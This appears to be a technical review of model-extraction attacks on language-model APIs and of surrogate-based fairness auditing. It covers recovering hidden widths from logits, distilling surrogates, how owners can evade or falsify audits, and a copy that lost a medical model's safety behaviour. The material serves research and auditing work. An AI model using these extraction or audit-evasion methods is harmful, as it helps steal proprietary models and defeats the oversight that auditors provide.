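Carlini and colleagues obtained OpenAI's permission to attack five of its models, as they stood in January 2024.

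| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for gpt-3.5. The researchers recovered the full layer only for ada and babbage, with very small errors apart from the unknown factor, and then deleted the data.

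Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and did publish an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo. In nearly 6,000 outputs, the contributions of successive dimensions dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, but the researchers put the width at 4,096 because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the count. This estimate is plausible, but it relies partly on that convention. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so they guessed a similar size for gpt-3.5-turbo, though they noted that the total could be much higher if the model activates only some of its parameters for each token.

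The last layer is a small part of a model. In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, $W$ has 8,192 × 32,000 entries, about 262 million, or 0.4% of the parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the share is about 1.9%. Even within the larger model's last layer, the unknown factor leaves about 67 million numbers undetermined. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layer before it, because the computation below the last layer is not linear. They also saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing $W$. A competitor learns the width, which hints at the model's total size, but can't run anything with the recovered layer.

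After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, report that major models no longer accept the queries the attack relied on. Hiding log-probabilities alone would not have stopped it, because someone copying the model can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, then infer its logit from the bias required. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were visible. As far as Finlayson and colleagues knew, removing logit bias does stop the attack.

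Auditors could use these queries too. Finlayson and colleagues propose identifying a model by its image, the set of outputs its last layer can produce. In a test on Pythia-70M, an output from one training checkpoint fitted that checkpoint's image but not those of the checkpoints just before and after it. An auditor who had recorded a commercial model's image could therefore detect an unannounced change. If the outputs changed but the image did not, the provider had probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. A new image would suggest more extensive retraining. The image could also expose a company selling someone else's open model as its own, unless the company had first fine-tuned the model, even slightly. When providers blocked these queries to prevent theft, auditors could no longer run these checks.

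### Training on the target's answers

Imitating behaviour needs no special interface. The copier collects pairs of a question $q$ and the target's answer, a sequence of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and adjusts the surrogate's weights to reduce

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(y_t \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $P$ is the probability the surrogate gives to the target's next token, given the question and the answer so far. A token to which the surrogate gave a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the total, and one to which it gave 0.9 adds only 0.1, so training concentrates on the places where the surrogate would have written something else. Text carries much less information than logits do. If the target was torn between "approve" and "refuse", the copier sees only the word it happened to choose.

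Liu and colleagues compared six methods built on this idea in October 2026. The target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and every surrogate started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each method was allowed 1,000 queries and received only the target's text output. Four methods drew their questions from a shared pool. Real conversations with chatbots supplied 80% of the pool, and public collections of questions on mathematics, science and general knowledge supplied the rest. A fifth method, Model Leeching, put questions from the pool into its own templates. The sixth, QEDKS, started with three seed questions and expanded them into 498 templated questions and 499 follow-ups to the target's answers.

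The researchers measured accuracy on six standard tests. They used BERTScore, rescaled so that unrelated sentences score about zero, to measure similarity to the target's text on another 3,000 prompts. Repetition is the share of four-word sequences in a response that repeat earlier ones.

| Method | What the surrogate learns from | Average accuracy | Text similarity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
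| SeqKD | The target's complete answers | 61.1% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| SODA | Pairs of answers, with the target's marked as better than the surrogate's | 61.1% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| Model Leeching | Only the answer parsed from each response | 61.1% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| QEDKS | Complete answers to its own questions | 59.1% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| LoRD | The target's answers and comparisons between the surrogate's own attempts | 57.4% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
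| GAD | A second model that learns to tell the surrogate's answers from the target's | 55.8% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

Three methods tied at about 61% accuracy, but their similarity to the target ranged from 0.07 to 0.34. The more elaborate methods did no better than plain imitation. LoRD scored almost four points lower than SeqKD, the simplest method in this comparison, although *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (2025) reports that LoRD is superior at copying commercial models. GAD's surrogate scored highest on school mathematics, at 86%, but more than half of the four-word sequences in its open-ended answers were repeats.

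Liu and colleagues call the similarity score fidelity, but a high score does not mean that two answers agree. BERTScore compares the words of two texts in context, so it can rate "the applicant qualifies for the loan" and "the applicant does not qualify for the loan" as similar.

More queries didn't reliably help either. The researchers repeated four of the attacks with 100 and with 10,000 queries. Each cell gives average accuracy, then text similarity.

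| Method | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7%, 0.343 | 61.1%, 0.337 | 60.5%, 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.9%, 0.344 | 61.1%, 0.338 | 61.4%, 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7%, 0.337 | 61.1%, 0.073 | 56.3%, −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.9%, 0.350 | 59.1%, 0.349 | 57.7%, 0.350 |

With 10,000 queries, the SeqKD and SODA surrogates kept their accuracy but began to repeat themselves heavily, and their text became less like the target's. Liu and colleagues did not tune the training settings separately for each number of queries, and doing so might have prevented these problems.

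### What the surrogate could already do

The results for 100 queries are suspiciously good, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was already a capable assistant before it was trained on the target's answers. Liu and colleagues give no scores for the original model, but their training settings allow an estimate. SeqKD went through its examples once and updated the surrogate after every 32, so 100 queries produced only three or four small updates. A surrogate trained that lightly must have been almost the same as the original, which suggests that the original would have scored about 60.7% for accuracy and 0.34 for similarity. If so, 1,000 queries improved the average by less than half a point and didn't make the text any more like the target's.

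Scores published elsewhere support this. Kurt (2026) tested the unmodified model while studying ways to compress it in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, and Meta published its own results in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Three of the tests overlap. HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday description, MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

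| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, tested by Kurt | 72.5% | 63.5% | 77.6% |
| Untouched, tested by Meta | – | 69.4% | 84.5% |
| After Model Leeching | 72.2% | 63.4% | 77.5% |
| After SeqKD | 72.2% | 58.6% | 84.8% |

The Model Leeching surrogate matches Kurt's scores for the original almost exactly. SeqKD may have raised the model's mathematics score by seven points or by almost nothing, depending on which earlier score is the right baseline, and the model may have lost some general knowledge. The comparison is rough because testers put different numbers of worked examples in the prompt, and GSM8K scores are sensitive to that. There was certainly more to copy, since Meta's 70-billion-parameter model of the same generation scored 83.6% on MMLU and 95.1% on GSM8K in Meta's tests.

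The similarity scores also seem to depend heavily on the starting model. Liu and colleagues tested defences on a different pair, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the target and Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, as the surrogate. SeqKD with 1,000 undefended answers gave a similarity of −0.019, compared with 0.337 for the Llama pair. The benchmark is a fair way to rank methods, but its 61% mostly reflects what the Llama surrogate could already do before extraction.

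### Style, ability and reasoning

Researchers have doubted how much ability imitation transfers since the first copies of ChatGPT. In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned open models on its answers and announced that they had nearly caught up. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained GPT-2 and the first LLaMA models (1.5 to 13 billion parameters) on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best surrogate's answers as at least equal to ChatGPT's.

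Scores on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, stayed flat or fell as the researchers added training data. The surrogates had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained surrogate did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT itself was a list 83% of the time. The surrogates' confident tone made their factual errors easy for raters to miss.

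Narrow imitation worked better than broad imitation. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before imitation training, 15 after training on broad conversations, and 27 after training on 6,000 synthetic questions like those in the test. ChatGPT scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that most of a model's ability comes from its original training, and that copiers would gain more from a better starting model than from more imitation data.

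Copiers now start from much better models, and the answers they collect often contain far more than a conversational reply. Since late 2024, developers have trained models to work through problems at length before answering, and a surrogate can learn from the written steps, called reasoning traces. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned small open models on about 800,000 outputs of its own R1 model, and even the 7-billion-parameter version outscored GPT-4o on competition mathematics. DeepSeek was lawfully distilling its own model, with full access and a very large number of examples, but the training used only text. The experiment showed that imitation can transfer a difficult skill when the examples show how to do the work and the starting model is already capable.

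*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested how much a student model learns from the written steps in another model's answers. Jiang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Qwen3-14B's answers to 10,000 mathematics, coding and general prompts. The student solved 67.8% of a set of competition mathematics problems when trained on complete answers, but 31.4% when trained on final answers without the working. Its programming score hardly changed, possibly because a program already contains the reasoning behind it.

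The experiment doesn't prove that the student gained 36 points of new ability from the working. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could already do mathematics, and training on bare answers may have taught it to stop working problems out. Either way, the content of the answers affected much more than the student's style, which no one would have expected from the 2023 results. This also helps explain why the prompts in the copying campaigns that Anthropic described asked for complete reasoning.

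### Why a useful copy can fail an audit

Competitors want a copy that is accurate on tasks, while auditors want fidelity, meaning agreement with the original model, and in language models the two are only loosely connected. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found no statistically significant correlation between how well language model students performed and how closely they agreed with their teachers. Even when student and teacher had the same design, agreement never reached 100% in the experiments of *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025).

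The original version of Model Leeching used answers from ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo to train a much smaller model for a single task, finding answers in a passage of text. The ChatGPT answers cost about $50, according to the security company Mindgard. The surrogate was exactly right on 75% of questions and gave exactly ChatGPT's answer on 73%. That might satisfy someone who wanted a cheap question-answering tool, but an auditor would have a surrogate that disagreed with the target on more than a quarter of questions, although some of the mismatches may be only differences in wording.

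A surrogate will sometimes disagree with a target that samples its answers, because the target can answer the same input differently each time. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) measured this variation in an AI agent by replaying 1,998 of its decisions 20 times each. Counting rare choices as heavily as common ones, the agent matched its earlier decision about 94% of the time with one set of information and about 79% with another. A surrogate that agreed with the agent 75% of the time would be close to the limit in the second case and well short of it in the first. Auditors therefore need to query the target repeatedly with the same input before they can interpret a surrogate's score.

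Surrogates may also lack the properties an auditor wants to examine. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes a copy of the medical model Meditron-7B, built on a LLaMA-3 model. On 1,000 ordinary medical questions, the surrogate's answers resembled those of the LLaMA-3 model more than Meditron's, and were slightly less similar to Meditron's than the LLaMA-3 model's answers were. The surrogate also lacked Meditron's safety behaviour, which its training examples had not covered. By contrast, the surrogates built by Gudibande and colleagues did learn to decline questionable requests as ChatGPT does, presumably because refusals were common in the conversations they trained on. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that distillation can also change a model's social biases without affecting its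 ordinary test scores.

Rare failures are the hardest to study this way. Suppose a target gives dangerous advice on one prompt in 1,000. A surrogate that never gives dangerous advice would match the target in this respect on 99.9% of prompts, but an auditor who examined the surrogate would miss the failure. The auditor can at least check whether training brought the surrogate closer to the target by giving the same new prompts to the target, the surrogate and the surrogate's starting model.

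## Auditing a system by building a surrogate

Language models are hard to copy faithfully, but many of the systems that auditors worry about are much simpler. Lenders, courts and police forces use models that turn a few dozen facts about a person into a score or a yes-or-no decision. An auditor with a surrogate of such a model can run it on any number of cases without paying for queries or alerting the owner, and can also look inside it. Ajarra and Basu point out that an auditor who has reconstructed a model effectively has white-box access, so can use any method that needs it, including methods for explaining decisions. But findings about the surrogate hold for the target only as far as the two agree.

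### Comparing a transparent copy with real outcomes

Some auditors can't query a model and have only a log of its past decisions. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) used datasets that listed facts about each person, the score a model had given them and what happened later, such as whether a borrower defaulted. One dataset contained scores from COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had obtained the scores through a public records request to Broward County, Florida.

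The researchers trained two models on each dataset. The mimic model is a surrogate, which learns to predict the score. The outcome model learns to predict what actually happened. Both have the same transparent form, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

$$c + h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2) + \dots$$

Each $h_i$ is a curve that the auditor can plot, and some versions add terms for pairs of features. The auditor can subtract the outcome model's age curve from the mimic model's. If the difference is positive at age 30, the black box assigns thirty-year-olds a higher risk than the outcomes justify. Tan and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for these differences. Where a score did not rise steadily with the observed risk, they rescaled it first.

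Two of the mimic models could be checked against published information about the original. The first copied a published formula for the risk that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. The formula gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 stops with 40 features, the mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other feature zero. The second copied a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The police had released 16 features along with the score, and said that it used only eight of them. The mimic model gave weight to those eight and none to the others, which included race and sex.

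For COMPAS, the two models agreed about the effect of prior offences. However, the mimic model assigned higher risk than the outcome model to African American defendants and to women, and lower risk to white defendants and to men. The models also disagreed about people aged 18 and 19 and those over 70, but the data included few people in either group. Tan and colleagues caution that the outcomes may themselves reflect past discrimination, in which case matching them would not make a score fair.

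For loans from the online lender Lending Club, having a mortgage in 2007 or 2008 raised the risk of default much more in the outcome model than in the mimic model. The company may have been slow to update its scores during the housing crisis.

The COMPAS surrogate was a poor copy, with a typical error of 2.0 points on a scale from 1 to 10. If the scores were spread evenly over the scale, guessing the average for everyone would give a typical error of 2.9. More flexible models did no better, and adding 3,000 people to the training data only reduced the error to 1.98, so the data probably lacked something that COMPAS used. Tan and colleagues tested whether the mimic and outcome models made their larger errors on the same people, as they should if a useful feature is missing. The correlation was weak but clear for COMPAS (between 0.10 and 0.13) and close to zero for the other three scores.

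This makes the finding about race harder to interpret. If COMPAS used a feature that is missing from the data and correlated with race, part of that feature's effect would appear in the mimic model as an effect of race. The difference in scores would be real, but the mimic model would show the wrong cause for it.

### Reconstructing a model through queries

An auditor who can query the target system can use active learning for a reconstruction audit. The auditor starts with a family of candidate models that should include the target, queries the target about applicants on whom the candidates disagree, and discards every candidate whose prediction differs from the target's answer. Any remaining candidate can then serve as the surrogate, and the auditor measures its demographic parity gap on a pool of applicants.

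Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income reaches a threshold, which the auditor knows is one of eight values. The auditor also has the incomes of 100 men and 100 women who might apply.

| Threshold | Men approved | Women approved | Gap | After first answer | After second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 points | ruled out | – |
| 20,000 | 95 | 90 | 5 points | ruled out | – |
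| 30,000 | 85 | 70 | 15 points | ruled out | – |
| 40,000 | 70 | 50 | 20 points | ruled out | – |
| 50,000 | 55 | 33 | 22 points | possible | possible |
| 60,000 | 40 | 20 | 20 points | possible | possible |
| 70,000 | 25 | 10 | 15 points | possible | ruled out |
| 80,000 | 10 | 3 | 7 points | possible | ruled out |

The auditor first asks about an applicant who earns 45,000, and the lender refuses. The auditor then asks about one who earns 65,000, and the lender approves. The threshold must be 50,000 or 60,000. A third query would determine which, but an auditor who only needs to know the gap to within one point can stop here and report a gap of 21 points.

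Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, made this early stop their rule. The auditor stops once the largest and smallest gaps among the surviving candidates differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, and reports the midpoint, which must be within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. To choose the queries, they define a cost for any set $V$ of surviving candidates. It is zero if the auditor can already stop, and otherwise

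$$\text{Cost}(V) = 1 + \min_x \max_y \text{Cost}(V_{x,y}),$$

where $V_{x,y}$ contains the candidates that give answer $y$ to input $x$. The auditor picks the input whose least helpful answer leaves the lowest cost. In the example, the cost at the start is three, so three queries are always enough.

Yan and Zhang proved that no deterministic strategy needs fewer queries in the worst case. Under standard assumptions, even approximating this worst-case number is computationally intractable for large families. They therefore designed a practical randomised version, which may need more queries by factors that grow with the logarithms of the numbers of candidates and possible inputs.

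Their stopping rule also protects against some changes to the model after the audit. Suppose the lender later raises its threshold from 50,000 to 60,000. The new model gives the same answers to both recorded queries, so an auditor who repeats them won't detect the change. But the gap has only moved from 22 to 20, so the reported 21 is still within one point. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays within $\varepsilon$ for every model in the family that is consistent with the recorded answers. The owner therefore can't change the gap by much without changing one of those answers.

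A random sample can give an accurate estimate without providing this protection. Yan and Zhang describe an auditor who queries half the members of a group, when the model family is flexible enough to allow any decisions for the other half. The owner can later change the group's approval rate by up to 50 percentage points without changing any recorded answer.

The practical method was tested on COMPAS and a student-performance dataset, using logistic regression and 20 to 120 queries. It left less room for manipulation than random sampling or ordinary active learning at every number of queries tested. Both it and ordinary active learning usually estimated the gap more accurately than random sampling, but neither was consistently more accurate than the other.

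The guarantee holds only if the target belongs to the family. If the lender in the example also considered where applicants live, the auditor might discard all eight candidates or keep one that is badly wrong about people the auditor never asked about.

### How copying errors become audit errors

In practice a surrogate usually disagrees with the target on some inputs. Let $e$ be the share of all applicants on whom they disagree, and let $p$ be the smaller group's share of applicants. If the disagreement rate is $e_1$ in the smaller group and $e_2$ in the larger one, then

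$$e = p\,e_1 + (1-p)\,e_2.$$

Within each group, the surrogate's approval rate can differ from the target's by at most the disagreement rate. The gap can therefore be wrong by at most $e_1 + e_2$. Since $1-p$ is at least as large as $p$, we also have $e \ge p(e_1+e_2)$, and so

$$\text{error in the gap} \le e_1 + e_2 \le \frac{e}{p}.$$

If a surrogate disagrees with its target on 2% of applicants and a minority makes up 10% of them, its estimate of the gap in approval rates can be off by 20 points. Among 1,000 applicants, 100 belong to the minority and the two models disagree on 20. In the worst case, all 20 are minority applicants whom the target refuses and the surrogate approves, so the surrogate's approval rate for the minority is 20 points too high. If the surrogate instead disagreed on 2% of each group, the gap would be off by at most four points.

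If a minority makes up 10% of applicants, the surrogate would have to agree with the target on 99.9% of all applicants to guarantee an error of at most one percentage point. Jagielski and colleagues found 93.4% agreement between identically trained image classifiers, and at that level the bound would allow an error of 66 percentage points.

Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, use the same bound to argue against reconstruction. They note that the bound is useful only if the surrogate's disagreement rate is smaller than the minority's share. Reconstruction also selects queries without regard to group membership, as Ajarra and Basu observe, so the surrogate's errors may well be concentrated in one group. An auditor can check for this by measuring disagreement separately in each group on fresh queries, which gives the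 tighter bound $e_1 + e_2$.

### Copying compared with direct estimation

The simplest alternative is to query the target about a random sample from each group and compare the approval rates. With $n$ queries per group and approval rates $r_1$ and $r_2$, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{r_1(1-r_1)+r_2(1-r_2)}{n}}.$$

Estimating the difference between two groups' rates requires the most queries when both rates are 50%. A margin of error of one percentage point at 95% confidence then requires about 19,200 queries per group. If both rates are 5%, about 3,650 per group are enough.

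A logistic model with 100 features that returns probabilities takes 101 queries to copy. The auditor can then run the copy on every applicant in the pool and calculate the gap exactly for those people. The pool still has to represent the population, but adding people to it requires no more queries. If the model returns only labels, copying it probably takes a thousand or more queries, which is still far fewer than random sampling needs. This estimate is based on the 900 queries that Chandrasekaran and colleagues used for 64 features.

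The comparison soon reverses for neural networks. The table's figures for networks come from the attacks by Carlini and colleagues, and its figures for direct estimation assume approval rates of 50%.

| Task | Queries |
|---|---|
| Copy a 100-feature logistic model that returns probabilities | 101 |
| Estimate the gap to within 5 points | 770 per group |
| Estimate the gap to within 1 point | 19,200 per group |
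| Estimate the gap to within 0.1 points | 1.9 million per group |
| Copy a neural network with 210 parameters | 66,000 |
| Copy a neural network with 100,480 parameters | 3.0 million |

Direct estimation takes 19,200 queries per group whether the model has 100 parameters or 70 billion. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many queries.

Yan and Zhang's theorems show the same trade-off. For linear models with $d$ features, normally distributed within each group, the best possible audit takes about $d$ or $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries, whichever is smaller, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also proved that for flexible families with a VC dimension of at least 1,600, some cases need at least on the order of the VC dimension or $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries, whichever is smaller. When the VC dimension is far above $1/\varepsilon^2$ (10,000 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$), no method of choosing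 queries does much better than random sampling in the hardest cases.

An imperfect surrogate can still save queries if the auditor corrects its errors. The auditor queries the target about a fresh random sample from each group, measures how far the surrogate's approval rate is off in that sample, and adjusts the surrogate's estimate of the gap between groups. If the two models disagree on 2% of each group, about 1,540 queries per group give a margin of error of one percentage point, because the auditor only has to estimate the small correction. A surrogate is also more useful when the auditor has many questions. Comparing 20 groups directly could take 384,000 queries, but an auditor with a good surrogate can compare them all using only the queries needed to build it.

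### When the owner can choose a flexible model

The protection against later changes is much harder to achieve than an accurate estimate. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, considered a family so flexible that it contains every possible way of labelling the inputs. In such a family, the target's answer about one applicant reveals nothing about its answers on others. After the audit, the owner could approve every man the auditor hadn't asked about and refuse every such woman, or do the reverse. The gap can therefore vary over a range of

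$$2 - (s_1 + s_2),$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the shares of the two groups that the auditor queried. An auditor who queries 10% of each group leaves a range of 180 points out of a possible 200. Only the number of queries in each group matters, so choosing them carefully is no better than choosing at random.

The same result applies if the auditor doesn't know which family the target belongs to, because then any labelling is possible. Outsiders who audit commercial models often don't know the family. Godinot and colleagues also extended the result to families that can fit any answers on a limited audit set while staying accurate elsewhere, as large neural networks often can. A company with such a model could train it to give acceptable answers to the auditor's queries and do as it liked with everyone else, without having to lie during the audit.

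To test this in practice, they tried about 500 configurations of linear models, simple neural networks, decision trees and boosted trees (which combine many small trees). The data covered 395 students, 6,172 COMPAS defendants and 22,268 people in an income survey, and each audit queried a random 10% of the people. Configurations that could fit random labels more easily left more room for manipulation. On the student and income data, the most flexible configurations came close to the full 200 points. The effect was smaller on COMPAS.

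The configurations that predicted best on the income and COMPAS data left almost no room to evade an audit. An honest company that wants an accurate model may therefore choose one that is easy to audit. But a company that wants to evade the audit can choose a more flexible configuration beforehand, which reduced accuracy by less than 1% in most of the experiments. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than black-box access, or should require companies to supply certificates of fairness that are easy to check.

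Random audits are still useful despite this result, because a random sample measures the gap at the time of the audit, however flexible the model is. It cannot guarantee that the gap will stay the same, but an auditor can test the model again later with new queries that the owner has not seen.

### Allowing the model to change

Ajarra and colleagues later questioned whether Yan and Zhang's guarantee was the right goal, because many models disagree with the target on a large share of inputs yet have almost the same gap, so an auditor has no reason to rule them out. Their Active Fourier Auditor estimates the gap without building a copy. It uses the fact that any yes-or-no function of yes-or-no features can be written as a weighted sum of products of those features, with every value coded as +1 or −1. In the simplest case, where all combinations of features are equally common, the gap equals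 one of these weights, the average product of the model's output and the person's group. Building a copy would require estimating the other weights too.

In the experiments, the method beat random sampling on all nine combinations of dataset and model. For logistic regression on COMPAS, its average error was 0.6 points, compared with 7.7 for random sampling. For a small neural network on the same data, its error was 14.7 points, compared with 22.5, but 14.7 is still too large for most audits. Yan and Zhang's approach ran on only one of the nine combinations. The theoretical gain is less impressive, because the number of queries still grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, as it does for random sampling.

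Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, argue that manipulation-proofness can leave an owner almost unable to change its model, because the answers it must preserve may be enough to reconstruct the model. But audits can take months, during which a lender may have good reason to replace a simple model if markets become volatile. In their scheme, the owner tells the auditor which family of models it plans to move to. The auditor then looks for models in that family with the same gap as the current one, without needing to know the current model's type. What they call a weak audit needs to find only one such model, while a strong audit finds them all. They prove that both are possible for any finite family, but that strong audits are impossible for families with unlimited flexibility (infinite VC dimension).

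These proposals are more realistic about how companies use models, but they don't overturn the 2024 impossibility result. They specify which models the owner may use, rather than providing a guarantee that holds whatever the owner does. Auditors would still need another way to catch an owner who secretly installs a model outside the approved set.

### When the owner gives false answers

All the guarantees so far assume that the owner answers honestly during the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) questions this assumption, citing a 2025 Reuters report about Meta. According to the report, Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found, so the platform looked cleaner to the regulators than to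 users.

A model's owner can hide a small gap in approval rates between two groups with very few false answers. In an audit with 200 queries per group, each false answer changes one group's approval rate by half a point, so two are enough to hide a one-point gap. If the smaller group has only 40 people, a single false answer can hide a gap of 2.5 points. Auditors can include some queries whose true answers they already know, for instance because they asked the same questions earlier as ordinary customers. But 20 such checks among 400 queries would have only about a 10% chance of catching an owner who falsified two answers at random.

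False answers are especially damaging to a reconstruction audit because a single one can make the auditor permanently discard the true model. In Ajarra and Basu's experiments on bias probes, an alternative designed to reveal less of the model, reconstruction exactly identified a linear model on COMPAS when the answers were honest. Under heavy falsification, reconstruction's average error rose to 7.4 points, and the owner concealed the unfairness in one run out of five.

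Godinot and colleagues propose hiding from the owner which queries the audit uses. The owner has to answer many more queries than the audit needs, and the auditor retrieves only some of the answers, using a cryptographic technique that prevents the owner from learning which ones. An extension of the technique lets the auditor verify that the owner has not changed its answers. The researchers prove that the owner must then falsify many more answers to hide the same gap, which makes a check more likely to catch one. The protocol requires no change to the model, but the owner has to take part, so it suits a regulator with legal powers better than a journalist or an academic.

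## Auditing a system without being able to copy it

An auditor who wants one number about a model, such as the gap in approval rates between men and women, doesn't need to know which model produced it. Suppose a lender approves six of ten men and four of ten women. Of the 1,048,576 possible sets of decisions on these 20 people, 125,970 have the same 20-point gap. Someone who learns only the gap can't tell which of these sets is the lender's. A reconstruction audit, by contrast, keeps narrowing down the candidates until the auditor has a copy.

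Ajarra and Basu measure in bits how much an audit leaks, counting one bit each time the number of candidates is halved. Cutting 1,000 candidates to 20 leaks 5.6 bits. In the lender's case, learning the gap leaks about 3 bits and learning every decision leaks 20.

### Asking only for differences

Ajarra and Basu propose restricting what the auditor receives. The auditor submits one person from each protected group and learns only the differences between the model's decisions on them. They call this a cross-group query, and they call the function that gives the answer to every such query a bias probe. If the two groups are men and women, and approval is coded as 1 and refusal as 0, the answer is the model's decision on the man minus its decision on the woman. It is 1 if the model approves only the man, −1 if it approves only the woman, and 0 if both get the same decision.

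In this example, the lender approves the first three of five men and the first two of five women. The table shows two ways to pair the men with the women.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Women, in order | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Women, in reverse order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
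| Difference | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.2 |

Both pairings give the demographic parity gap of 20 points. Each person's decision enters the sum once, so the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages, however the auditor pairs people. The same holds for samples, provided each person is drawn at random from their own group.

The pairing does affect how much the auditor learns about individuals. An answer of 1 or −1 reveals both decisions because only one combination produces it, while a 0 could mean two approvals or two refusals. The first pairing reveals two of the ten decisions for certain, and the second reveals all ten.

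Ajarra and Basu therefore fix the method of pairing before the audit starts. The auditor may choose which pairs to ask about, but may not change the pairing in response to the answers. Without such a rule, a single non-zero answer could undo the protection. Once the auditor knows that the lender approves a certain man, the auditor can pair him with each woman in turn and learn the lender's decision about every woman. The rule would also have to limit how often the same person can appear.

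### How many comparisons it takes

The audit method resembles reconstruction but works on differences. The auditor starts with every pattern of differences that the model's family could produce, draws pairs at random, and queries the model only on pairs where the remaining patterns disagree. Any pattern left at the end gives an estimate of the gap and, unlike an overall average, shows where the gap is largest, for instance among applicants with low incomes.

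Two quantities determine the number of queries. One is the star number, $s$, which here counts the pairs that the family can single out instead of the individual inputs. The other, $D$, extends the VC dimension to functions with more than two possible answers. If the auditor wants a pattern that is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of pairs, then at a fixed confidence, and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the number of queries needed lies between

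$$\max\{D,\ \min(s,\ 1/\varepsilon)\} \quad\text{and}\quad \min(s,\ D/\varepsilon).$$

With $s = 50$, $D = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, both bounds are 50. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, they are 10 and 50, so the theory is less precise for rough audits.

Ajarra and Basu give an example in which differences are much easier to learn than the model. For classifiers that divide a plane by a line through the origin, the ordinary star number is infinite, but the star number for pairs is three if the auditor may compare each person only with someone a quarter turn away around the origin. They also show that the star number for pairs becomes infinite again if the auditor may compare people at opposite points, because those differences reveal the decisions themselves. The advantage depends on a special pairing that may not be possible with real loan applicants.

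An auditor who only wants to estimate the gap can average the answers to random pairs, without using this theory or knowing the model's family. This takes about as many pairs as direct estimation takes queries per group.

### What the hardness proof covers

Ajarra and Basu also present a theorem that recovering a model from its bias probe is NP-hard. Their proof covers the narrower problem of deciding whether at most $B$ queries, chosen from a finite list of permitted cross-group queries, can distinguish every model on a finite list of candidates from every other. They prove that this problem is NP-complete by reducing a known problem to it. The known problem is like finding the smallest set of medical tests that can tell apart all the diseases on a list.

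An attacker doesn't need the smallest set, because a greedy rule that repeatedly picks the query separating the most remaining pairs of candidates finds a set larger by at most a logarithmic factor. The reduction would also work for ordinary queries about single people, and a few of those are enough to copy a linear model. The theorem therefore gives little reason to think that cross-group queries are safer than ordinary ones.

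### Accuracy and leakage in the experiments

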